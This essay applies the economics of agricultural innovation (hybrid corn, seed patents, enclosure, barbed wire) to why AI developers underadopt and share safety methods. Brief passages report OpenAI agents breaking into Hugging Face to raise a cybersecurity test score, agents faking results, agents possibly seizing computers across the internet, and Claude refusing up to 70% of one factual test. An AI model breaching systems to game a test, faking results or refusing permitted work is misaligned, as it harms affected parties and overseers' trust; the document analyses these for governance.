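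Hybrids also get too much credit for the later rise in corn yields. American farmers averaged about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 at the start of this century. But Sutch pointed out in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption* (2008) that yields of wheat, cotton, potatoes and several other crops began rising at about the same time. Hybrid seed cannot explain those increases, and he gives more weight to cheap synthetic fertiliser.

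Farmers who switched also gave something up. Many had taken pride in choosing seed from their own crop, and now they had to deal with a salesman every year. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, a Marxist critique, treats the new seed as a case of capital taking control of corn growing, and disputes economists' usual view that it simply benefited society. But farmers were free to keep planting their old varieties, and by 1960 they had abandoned them on 96% of the country's corn acreage.

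### Patents on seeds

Breeders of wheat, barley, beans and carrots had no such natural protection. The flowers of these plants contain both male and female parts and usually fertilise themselves, so hybrids are very difficult to produce. Corn, spinach and cucumbers have separate male and female flowers, which makes them much easier to cross. In 1982 American farmers planted more than 90% of their wheat area with saved seed, but only 5% of their corn area.

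Congress had tried to help breeders twice, with little effect. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 covered only plants that growers multiply without seed, for example from cuttings, which left out most major crops. Moser and Rhode (2011), in *Did Plant Patents Create American Rose*, describe the act as the first step towards property rights in living inventions but argue that it did little for innovation. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 offered certificates for new seed varieties, but farmers could still save and replant the seed, and other breeders could use it to develop their own varieties.

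Moscona checked whether investors valued the certificates. He found no sign that a company's share price rose when it received one. But when a company received a full patent on a plant, its shares did measurably better over the next two days, especially if the crop was hard to hybridise.

Full patents became available in 1985, when an appeal board at the US Patent and Trademark Office ruled that they could cover seeds and plants. The decision, *Ex parte Hibberd*, surprised the industry and created a useful natural experiment. It gave breeders of crops with perfect flowers, such as wheat and beans, protection they had never had, while breeders of other crops, such as corn and cucumbers, already had most of it through hybrids. Moscona therefore compared the two groups before and after the ruling. He counted new varieties of 113 crops between 1975 and 1995, using a list the Department of Agriculture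 keeps to prevent fraud in the seed market.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1985. In the decade after the ruling, the number of new varieties of the newly protected crops rose by 119% relative to the others. Crops that were easy to hybridise had a large lead before the ruling, but it had disappeared by the early 1990s.

A patent does several things, including requiring the inventor to publish the details, but protecting repeat sales seems to have mattered most. Moscona found a large effect for crops that farmers replant every year or two, but no detectable effect for perennials, which bring a breeder few repeat sales anyway. Private research spending rose for the newly protected crops, while public spending did not change noticeably. His private spending figures leave out projects that received no public money.

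Breeders may bring out trivial variations and charge more for them, so more varieties do not necessarily help farmers. Moscona found that yields of the newly protected crops rose by 10–11% relative to the others, although this estimate is less precise than the one for varieties. He also found that farmland gained more value in counties suited to the newly protected crops. Land prices reflect the profits farmers expect after paying for their seed. He estimated that patents had raised the total value of US farmland by 7.5%, or roughly $80 billion, in 2002, assuming that they did not affect land values in counties suited only to crops like corn.

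Farmers in the counties more affected by the patents spent more on seed, but the average farmer gained more than he paid. Profits rose clearly only in the quarter of counties with the largest farms, though the difference between these and the other counties could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Before 1985, some small farms had stayed profitable only by saving seed for several seasons. Large farms also increased their share of revenue, but only slightly, and most of the consolidation of American farming had happened decades earlier.

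The method compares two groups of crops, so it would exaggerate the effect if breeders had moved their staff from corn to wheat. That seems unlikely, since releases of the easily hybridised crops did not fall. A bigger question is whether the result applies outside farming. Seeds copy themselves, so a breeder without a patent can do almost nothing to keep customers paying, whereas Moscona points out that inventors in other industries can often keep a technique secret.

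### English enclosure

Some of the most useful farming techniques in eighteenth-century England had no owner. Any farmer could learn to sow turnips or rotate four crops in a fixed order, and both practices helped exhausted soil recover. But many farmers could not use these techniques because they did not decide alone how to farm their land.

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes still had some form of shared farming, according to the Hoover Institution. Farmers there owned or held narrow strips of land scattered across two or three huge "open fields", and villagers shared pastures and meadows. To try a new crop or rotation, a farmer needed the cooperation of neighbours with strips in the same field, and their interests often differed.

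Enclosure replaced the strips and the common land with separate, compact farms. At first it required the agreement of every landowner, as NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* explains, so a single owner could block the enclosure of a whole parish. Some parishes got round this by enclosing piece by piece, often inefficiently. Parliament later allowed the owners of three-quarters of the land, by value, to petition for an act that enclosed the entire parish, even if the others objected. Because the threshold depended on the value of the land and not the number of owners, one great landlord could in principle overrule dozens of smallholders.

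*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) measures the effect of enclosure by comparing parishes that Parliament enclosed between 1750 and 1830 with parishes that it did not. A plain comparison would mislead, because landowners were more likely to petition for enclosure where they expected to gain. The paper therefore uses a feature of parliamentary procedure that made enclosure more likely without affecting the harvest directly.

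A committee, typically of local members of Parliament, checked each enclosure petition against a long list of formal rules. Petitions that failed often did so on technicalities. For each parish, Heldring and colleagues calculated how often petitions from nearby parishes succeeded, using parishes that would have faced a similar committee. They left out the parish itself so that its own soil and politics could not affect the figure. A high success rate among its neighbours made a parish's enclosure more likely, for reasons that probably had little to do with the quality of its land.

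Using this method, they found that enclosure had raised wheat yields 45% by about 1830. Enclosed parishes also grew more turnips, used more four-course rotation, had better roads and produced more farming patents. In a separate comparison that followed individual plots owned by charities, rents rose about 25% after enclosure. These figures do not isolate the effect of private ownership, because an enclosure act also joined up scattered plots and laid out new roads, either of which could have raised output by itself.

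The 45% is far above what most economic historians had come to believe. The high estimates go back to 1808, when the agricultural writer Arthur Young compared two neighbouring parishes with similar soil. He found wheat yields 50% higher in enclosed Childersley than in unenclosed Hardwicke, according to a research presentation by Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022). Two parishes are weak evidence, and in the late twentieth century Robert Allen concluded from a much broader study that parliamentary enclosure had raised output only slightly and had mainly made landholding more unequal. *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)*, by the historian Summerhill, framed the dispute over productivity as Young's two parishes against the findings of Allen and Gregory Clark.

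Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different parishes. The 45% estimate applies to parishes where landowners wanted enclosure enough to consider a petition, and where a committee's attitude could decide whether it happened. Many other parishes had already enclosed informally or had little to gain. Heldring and colleagues' estimate of the average effect across all parishes was 75–78% lower, a yield gain of roughly 10%, which is much closer to Allen's estimate. Enclosure seems to have raised yields substantially only where shared fields were holding farmers back.

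The two sides agree that enclosure increased inequality. Heldring and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all plots have the same value and approaches 1 if a single plot accounts for nearly all the value. The average was already high, at 0.74, and enclosure raised it by 0.22. Villagers who had grazed animals on the common by custom often struggled to prove a right to compensation, and some rights did not qualify for any. Owners had to pay for the legal process, and those who could not borrow might have to sell their land. More people left the enclosed parishes. Karl Marx called enclosure a form of robbery, and higher wheat yields do not refute that charge, because most of the people who lost their grazing did not harvest the extra wheat.

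### Barbed wire on the American plains

Settlers on the American plains in the 1870s had legal title to their farms but could not easily protect their crops. Cattle roamed freely, and in many places the law made farmers responsible for fencing them out. Wooden fences were affordable near forests but prohibitively expensive on open grassland. Barbed wire, whose most successful design Joseph Glidden patented in 1874, made fencing cheap almost everywhere.

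The economist Richard Hornbeck (2010), in *Barbed Wire*, measured the effects of the fences by comparing how counties with different amounts of woodland developed as wire spread between 1880 and 1900. Counties with little woodland had the most to gain from wire. Settlement, the share of land that farmers improved, and land values all rose more in the counties with the least woodland. Farmers there also shifted towards the crops that most needed protection from cattle, and the productivity of those crops rose.

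The pattern across crops is the most persuasive evidence, because a new railway could also have raised land values on the open plains but would not obviously have favoured the crops that cattle were most likely to damage. Hornbeck concluded that a land title alone had not given farmers enough security to invest. Some large ranchers also used barbed wire to shut other people out of public land, until Congress banned the practice in 1885.

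### Four functions

Across these cases, new techniques spread once someone had dealt with one or more of four problems.

| Function | Obstacle in farming | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the inventor | Farmers could save seed instead of buying it again | Hybrids, and patents after 1985 |
| Letting the user keep the gains | Farmers shared control of fields, or lost crops to roaming cattle | Enclosure and barbed wire |
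| Funding local adaptation | Small or poor markets did not repay the cost of breeding | Public experiment stations, and later the profits of seed companies |
| Overriding holdouts | One landowner could block change for a whole parish | Parliament's three-quarters rule |

Property rights paid inventors and protected users, but they did not perform all four functions. Sellers of hybrid seed still went to the richest markets first, and much of the early breeding for other regions depended on public money. To override holdouts, Parliament had to weaken property rights by taking away each landowner's power to refuse.

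## When is a safety method a public good that developers underadopt?

Someone who calls AI safety a public good may mean that any developer can copy a published method or that other people gain when a developer uses one, and either can be true without the other. English farmers could freely copy turnip-growing and crop rotation, so the knowledge was a public good, but the benefit of using it was mostly private because farmers with enclosed farms kept the bigger harvests. With many AI safety methods, much of the benefit of use goes to people outside the company.

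### Knowing a method and using it

| | Mostly the developer gains from use | Outsiders gain a lot from use |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can copy the method** | Published training on human preferences | A published test for dangerous abilities |
| **Only the inventor knows the method** | A secret way to reduce wrong answers that annoy customers | A secret defence against theft of model weights |

If rivals can copy a safety method freely, its inventor can't charge them for it, so companies may invent too few methods. Free copying also makes adoption cheaper, so it can't explain why a developer ignores a published method. Benefits to people outside the company can explain this, because they leave the developer with too little of the gain to justify adopting the method.

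The case for treating knowledge as a public good is fairly strong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that basic research has large upfront costs and benefits many people who did not pay for it, which is the usual argument for public research grants. It also raises the question of how much AI safety research is basic research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes copying by other developers as part of the company's strategy. He hoped from the start that they would adopt the safety methods it published.

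Blomquist and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, sometimes conflate the two ideas. In one passage they argue that safety measures naturally protect people beyond the company that introduces them. Their example is research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (making a model harder to break), which produces knowledge that eventually influences the whole field. This example shows that methods are easy to copy, but not that anyone is safer, because research protects people only if developers apply it.

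Elsewhere, Blomquist and colleagues more carefully distinguish the goal of safe AI from tools such as tests and standards, which a company or country can keep to itself. They also warn that companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to share the results.

Their description therefore fits a published method and a low risk of catastrophe, which protects everyone whether or not they paid for it, but running the method is a private expense for the developer, so the description does not fit the decision to run it.

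Some benefits to third parties are not public goods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. A filter that blocks such a request protects one particular victim rather than everybody, but the developer's incentive to provide it is as weak as its incentive to provide a public good.

### The adoption condition

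A developer that considers only its own costs and savings will adopt a method if

b + sE ≥ c

Here c is the cost of the method, b is what the method saves the developer, and E is what it saves the public. s is the share of public losses that the developer must bear, from 0 to 1.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four developers and a method costs each developer that adopts it $10 million. Each adoption saves the adopter $4 million, each of its three rivals $3 million and the public $20 million. The rivals might gain because an accident at one company would damage public trust in all of them.

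| Who decides | Savings they count ($ million) | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 4 | No |
| Four developers acting together | 4 + (3 × 3) = 13 | Yes |
| Society as a whole | 4 + 9 + 20 = 33 | Yes |

No developer adopts the method alone, because it would pay $10 million to save $4 million. Yet society gains $33 million for every $10 million spent, and the developers would save money if all four adopted it. Each would pay $10 million and save $13 million, because it would also benefit from the other three adopting the method.

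An industry agreement could achieve this, but each member would be tempted to cheat. A developer that keeps the agreement gains a net $3 million, while one that quietly drops the method pays nothing and still gains $9 million from its rivals' use of it. The remaining three would then break even, each saving the $10 million it spends. If a second developer dropped out, the last two would lose money.

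*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Collaboration could give all four developers a method sooner, and perhaps a cheaper one. If the cost stayed at $10 million, none of them would use the method without a further agreement on adoption, but if joint research cut the cost below $4 million, all four would adopt it without one.

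A developer would also adopt the method if it had to bear enough of the public's losses. In the example, it would need to bear 30% of them, since 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10. If it also had to bear the same share of its rivals' losses, about 21% would be enough.

The share of the harm that a developer bears depends on court rulings and on the nature of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses.

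Recruits and customers can raise b by rewarding a careful company. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. But he gives no figures, and he runs a company that would benefit from a reputation for responsibility. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission, which suggests that these rewards did not always make up for what it gave up.

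### Weakest links and best shots

The example assumes that each adoption brings the same benefit, however many other developers adopt. In practice, the benefit often depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared cases where protection depends on the total effort, the smallest effort or the largest.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine. In the total-effort case, a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, attackers can climb over the lowest section, so the city is only as safe as that section. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so one very good wall is enough. If four builders put in 1, 3, 4 and 8 days of work, the effective defence is 16 days under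 total effort, 1 under weakest link and 8 under best shot.

These rules create different temptations to free ride, or benefit from other people's efforts without contributing. Under best shot, everyone can leave the job to someone else. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the same happens under total effort. Under weakest link, free riding is pointless because a builder who slacks off lowers the defence for everyone, including himself. But nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest neighbour, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit. The group can get stuck below even that limit if each member expects little from the others.

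Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people who contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

Inventing a safety method is close to a best-shot problem, because one good inventor can supply every developer. Using the method is often closer to a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues apply the terms similarly. They suggest concentrating resources on possible breakthroughs, such as mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended, while ensuring basic monitoring wherever people develop or use AI.

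Everyone who benefits from Varian's wall also helps to build it. If the builders are identical, the best outcome they can reach by themselves under the weakest-link rule is also the best for society. In the AI industry, safety work also protects the public, a much larger group that doesn't take part in it, so developers may all agree on a level of protection that is too low for everyone else.

AI accidents also do not follow the weakest-link rule exactly, because a careful developer can still have an accident. Suppose that each of four developers independently has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given period, or 1% if it uses a certain method. If none uses the method, the chance that all four avoid an accident is 0.95⁴, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

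| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 15.1% |
| 2 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

Every adoption here removes between three and four percentage points of risk, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule the first three would not reduce risk at all. The last adoption removes only slightly more than the others, but it halves the remaining risk, so a single holdout matters a great deal once everyone else has adopted.

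The chance of at least one accident rises with the number of developers. With ten developers, it would be 40% if none used the method and nearly 10% if all did. These figures would be wrong if accidents had a common cause, such as a flawed method that all the developers relied on.

### When rivals' precautions make one's own more valuable

In December 1988, a bomb in a bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to the Pan Am plane in London, and it was not inspected in Frankfurt or London. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage to study precautions whose value depends on what others do.

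They imagined two identical airlines that could each pay to screen the bags they check in, but not bags transferred from the other. A successful bombing costs an airline 1,000. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. These probabilities are much too high, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Screening saves an airline 20% of 1,000, or 200, if the other airline also screens its bags. If the other airline does not, screening saves only 180, because there is a 10% chance that a transferred bomb will destroy the plane anyway. If screening costs 185, each airline will screen only if the other does. It is therefore stable for both to screen or for neither to, although both airlines are better off when both screen.

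The same thing can happen with AI developers if an accident at one company ruins them all, for instance because governments respond by shutting down the industry. Suppose that any accident would cost each of the four developers 100, and that the chances of an accident are the same as before. Adopting the method reduces a developer's own risk by four percentage points. That only helps if none of its rivals has an accident, so the value of adopting is

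100 × 0.04 × (chance that no rival has an accident)

| Rivals using the method | Value of adopting it | Adopt at a cost of 3.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.43 | No |
| 1 | 3.57 | No |
| 2 | 3.72 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.88 | Yes |

At an adoption cost of 3.6, universal adoption and no adoption are both stable. If nobody adopts, each developer expects to lose 18.5. If everybody adopts, each loses 3.9 on average plus the adoption cost of 3.6, for a total of 7.5. Yet a developer that expects no one else to adopt would save only 0.17 by not adopting.

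If two of the four developers promised to adopt the method, the third would follow because two of its rivals were adopting it, and then the fourth would too. Once all four had adopted it, the first two would have no reason to go back. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can start such a shift the minimum critical coalition, and show that persuading this group is also the cheapest way to bring the shift about.

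But in this example a promise works only within a narrow range of costs, from 3.43 to 3.88. Below that range, a developer would adopt regardless of what its rivals did. Above it, a developer would refuse even if all its rivals adopted. All four developers would still be better off adopting together at any cost up to about 14.6, but between 3.88 and 14.6 they would need an enforceable agreement, because each would prefer to free ride.

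The range of costs that allows two stable outcomes widens when the danger is greater. If a developer without the method had a 30% chance of an accident instead of 5%, the range would run from about 10 to 28. Leading by example is therefore more likely to work when developers believe their rivals could destroy the whole industry.

Adopting the method alone is also worth less when there are more developers. With 20 developers and the original 5% risk, it would be worth only 1.5 instead of 3.43, because one of the other 19 would probably have an accident anyway. Kunreuther and Heal found the same pattern in computer networks, where one infected machine can endanger all the others. If the other machines stay unprotected, the benefit of protecting one machine shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

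In other cases, people have less reason to protect themselves when others are protected. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination against a disease that people catch only from each other. If everybody else is vaccinated, the last person gains nothing from the vaccine. An AI accident that hurts only the responsible company does not fit the airline model either. It may even help rivals by sending them customers, in which case the $3 million gain to each rival in the earlier example becomes a loss.

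### Who gains from five techniques

The five techniques below differ in how their benefits are divided. The entries are rough judgements and would vary between developers.

| Technique | The developer using it | Its rivals | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Gains a lot from a better product | Gain little and may lose customers | Gains from fewer offensive or misleading answers |
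| Filters against misuse | Avoids some scandals but annoys some customers | Gain little | Gains a lot, unless misusers can easily switch models |
| Protection of model weights | Keeps a very valuable asset | May gain or lose | Gains a lot if the model is dangerous |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Gets an early warning, sometimes an unwelcome one | Can reuse published tests | Gains if the developer acts on the results |
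| Delaying a release | Loses sales | Gain customers | Gains if the developer uses the time well |

#### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences gives the developer the clearest private benefit, because people prefer the resulting model, but the developer may not keep the whole gain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

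The agencies will pay more for a safer model, so the developer profits from making it safer even though it bears none of the damage directly. But it bargains over the price with each agency, and the agencies keep part of the gain, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for itself and the agencies combined. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot helps each of them take business from the others.

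Tsoy's model covers everyday problems that more training data can reduce, including those developers address through human feedback. It leaves out catastrophic risks, and its result is theoretical. The rapid spread of preference training suggests developers kept enough of the benefit to make using it worthwhile.

#### Filters and weight security

Filters against misuse mainly protect people who are not the developer's customers. The value of these filters also depends on whether other developers use them. If three of four equally capable chatbots refuse to help with a crime, a determined criminal can use the fourth. The filters may still stop people who give up after one refusal.

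Weight security is unusual because the developer and the public both have a lot to lose. A developer does not want a competitor to steal an expensive model. But the developer's loss is mostly commercial, whereas a thief could use the model to attack other people. The developer may therefore buy enough protection to deter a rival company but not a foreign intelligence service.

A developer's security might benefit its rivals, because a thief could use a stolen model to attack them. It might also harm them, because if one company visibly improves its defences, a thief may target a less protected rival instead.

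#### Dangerous-capability tests

Blomquist and colleagues note that developers can share evaluation tools widely without using them up. They also list testing methods among the safety work that a company can separate from making its models more powerful, so sharing a test reveals less to competitors.

Each developer must still use its own resources to run the test and respond to the results. After a worrying result, a developer may have to add protections or hold back a product. A developer might therefore prefer a weak test, even when a better one is free.

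#### Delaying a release

Delay is the hardest technique to justify commercially, because a developer that waits loses sales, possibly to its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about delays for extra testing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

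Shared risk only partly explains why developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each would benefit from arriving first and takes account of only part of the danger its speed creates. They pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

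Gan then estimated how much of the extra risk of catastrophe came from each cause. When full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the contest for first place accounted for 65% of the extra risk, and developers' neglect of the danger to their rivals accounted for the rest. The contest's share fell to 44% when the chance of catastrophe was 25%. These percentages are averages, because each cause's share depends on which cause one removes first.

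These results come from an invented scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan's common rule also leaves out losses to the public, and counting those losses would strengthen the case for going slower. The model suggests that one developer's restraint would achieve much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

#### Does this match what developers did?

This pattern fits some of what developers have done. Preference training, which makes products more attractive, spread quickly, while watermarks, which mostly help people outside the company, did not. Leading developers have also weakened their promises to halt work on a dangerous model, and keeping those promises would be very costly.

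Safety frameworks spread quickly, although their main purpose is to protect the public. This need not contradict the adoption condition, because a low c and some political pressure can be enough even when b is small. Writing a policy document takes little work, and governments had publicly asked for one. The techniques discussed here are only weak evidence for the condition, because there are so few of them and their outcomes were already known.

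### Would companies do the work anyway?

Developers often spend more on safety after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

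The breach also affected a rival. Amodei gave the breach as one of two reasons developers should slow down, and argued that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

An accident can lead a developer to adopt a safety method by raising its estimate of b, the amount the method would save it. If the breach convinced a developer that the $10 million method would save it $11 million instead of $4 million, the developer would adopt the method without outside pressure.

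This leads to an objection to outside funding for more safety work. Suppose companies spend more on safety after each visible accident and less when accidents become rare. A charity that funds similar work will make accidents rarer, so the companies will spend less, and the public may end up no safer. Preventing small accidents could even be harmful if those accidents would have persuaded governments to prevent larger ones.

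Economic theory gives this objection some support. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by the economists Orszag and Stiglitz, who found that homeowners tend to invest less in protection when the government invests more. In Varian's total-effort case, work done by others fully replaces a developer's own. If a developer wants 10 units of safety work done and somebody else supplies 4, it will supply only 6.

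But whether one developer's effort replaces another's depends on how their efforts combine. Under the weakest-link rule, stronger protection at one company does not let another reduce its own, and may encourage it to catch up. In the interdependent security example, each adoption makes the method more valuable to the remaining developers. If outside money helped two developers adopt it, the other two would adopt it too.

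Companies also respond mainly to accidents that they notice and that hurt them. Someone who suffers from a fake intimate image may never find out which company's model produced it. If developers would not have spent anything on preventing that harm, outside work on it does not replace work they would have done themselves.

Waiting for accidents is also risky when the next one could be much worse. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's judgement, but a catastrophe could happen without smaller accidents first that developers could learn from.

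The objection is strongest for work that companies would soon do for their own customers, such as stopping an agent from deleting files it was supposed to keep, and weaker for methods that mostly benefit the public. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how developers changed their own safety budgets when outside money arrived.

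## Who develops safety methods and passes them on when no one can own them?

One good inventor can supply a safety method to every developer, but someone must pay for the research and then let competitors use the result. Seed companies recovered their costs from farmers who had to buy new seed each year, whereas a developer that reads about an alignment method can use it indefinitely without paying.

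### Why copying discourages invention

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in 1962. Knowledge costs a lot to produce but almost nothing to copy. Once it exists, society benefits most if it is free, because one more user adds no cost, but then the inventor earns nothing from it.

Suppose that a method costs $20 million to develop and saves each of five large developers $8 million, or $40 million in total. If one of them invents the method and the others copy it, the inventor loses $12 million overall. If it could charge the other four $5 million each, it would instead gain $8 million. But at that price, a smaller company that would save only $3 million would go without the method, even though letting it use the method would cost nobody anything.

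Arrow also noticed that ideas are awkward to sell. A buyer wants to know how a method works before paying for it, but once the seller explains it, the buyer already has it. A researcher with a new way to stop AI agents from cheating would face this problem when trying to sell it to OpenAI.

### How inventors profit anyway

In 1986 David Teece, another economist, asked why some inventors get rich from ideas that anyone can copy while others do not. He argued that an idea earns money only when combined with other things, such as factories, a sales force or a trusted brand, and that the profit goes to whoever owns these "complementary assets". The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, a medical X-ray machine, but had little experience of selling to hospitals and servicing their equipment. General Electric had that experience, and within a decade EMI had left the business.

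The largest AI developers own many such assets, including computing power, experienced engineers and widely used products. OpenAI helped publish the method for training on human preferences and still made a lot of money from it through ChatGPT. By contrast, the University of Maryland researchers who designed a text watermark had no chatbot of their own to put it in.

Teece's answer therefore works for methods that make a product better. It applies much less to a test whose main effect is to delay a release, because the test gives the developer nothing extra to sell. Someone who does not depend on sales may have to invent such tests.

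### What protects a safety method

Companies can protect an invention with secrecy, patents or a head start over their rivals. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed nearly 1,500 research units of American manufacturers in 1994 and found that most industries relied more on secrecy and head starts than on patents.

Patents seem to protect alignment methods even less. A patent holder must publish the details and then catch people who use them without permission, which is hard because most training happens inside a company, where outsiders can't see which method the engineers used. OpenAI has also pledged to use its own patents only defensively.

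Secrecy works better, especially for security practices, but secrets still leak. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" between developers. Head starts are also short. Eight other well-known developers reported training on human preferences within two years of OpenAI's first commercial use of the technique.

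Companies that want a reputation for safety have a reason to share their methods, since they get credit for a method only if people hear about it. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the patent for free, and still became famous for safety.

### Reasons to share

A developer may give a method away because a rival's accident would hurt it too. In the earlier example of four developers, where any accident costs each of them 100, the chance of at least one accident falls from 15.1% if only the inventor uses the method to 3.9% if all four do. Sharing is then worth about 11 to the inventor, so it should share unless secrecy would add more than that to its profit. This assumes the rivals adopt the method once they have it, which they may not.

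A lower rate of rare failures is also hard to market. Suppose one company's agent does something disastrous in one task out of 1,000 and another's in one out of 10,000. A customer who gives each agent 100 tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster from the better agent and about a 90% chance of seeing none from the worse one. Most customers would never notice the difference. Advertising it would also remind them that such products can be dangerous.

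### Reasons to withhold

Everyday reliability is easier to sell. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which describes itself as speculative in places, suggests that a developer may want corporate customers to see it as the only safe supplier. Some safety methods also make a model more useful. An agent that does not fake its results is worth more to customers, so its developer may not want competitors to have the same improvement.

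The post adds some less obvious motives. A developer that expects strict laws may keep its methods private so that it can comply before its rivals do. If a method works but costs too much to run, publishing it may prompt people to ask why the company does not use it. Describing a problem without offering a solution can also make the company look bad.

Developers also withhold safety work for reasons that are better for the public. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could help criminals, and some alignment research could help rivals build more powerful systems. Often the reason is lack of time, since writing a good paper takes weeks and a team under pressure may prefer to fix the next problem. The author thinks such harmless reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work.

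Based on these arguments, developers will probably share methods that guard against rare disasters more readily than methods that make a product pleasant or dependable. But they may still keep secret a method that guards against a rare disaster if sharing it would help attackers or make rivals' models more capable.

### What developers publish

Developers publish a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. After adjustment for joint authorship, such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

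The companies wrote mostly about alignment and pre-release testing, and much less about what happens once people use the product. Strauss and colleagues found 8 company papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities, and only 6 company papers on topics such as flattery, persuasion and addiction. Only 4 papers in the whole collection covered moderating and filtering a model's output, although filters are a common safeguard.

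This only partly fits the prediction. Filters and fixes for flattery are part of the everyday product, so a developer has more reason to keep what it knows about them private. But alignment methods often improve the product too, and companies published many of those. Strauss and colleagues suspect the gaps also exist because research on harm from a live product could help people sue its maker.

They also found some evidence that publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That decline covers AI research in general, so it does not show that safety research fell. The counts are also imperfect because an AI model sorted the papers and the collection lacks a proper record of OpenAI's influential 2022 paper on human feedback. Their main weakness is that they include only published papers, so they can't be used to measure what share of the work stayed private.

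The best evidence of how much safety work OpenAI publishes comes from current and former employees, who disagree. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its work relevant to extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, remembered pushback against papers that drew attention to such risks. These accounts can all be true, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

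The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers told the post's author that they were largely free to publish safety work but weighed its usefulness against the effort and other drawbacks.

Companies may keep safety knowledge to themselves when safety is a condition of doing business, as it is for self-driving cars. In a 2025 study that the post describes, employees of self-driving car companies saw safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road, so a company that solves a safety problem first can also reach the market first. If AI rules become as strict, developers may invest more in safety and publish less of their safety research.

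### Exchanges between rivals

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published unflattering findings about the other. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

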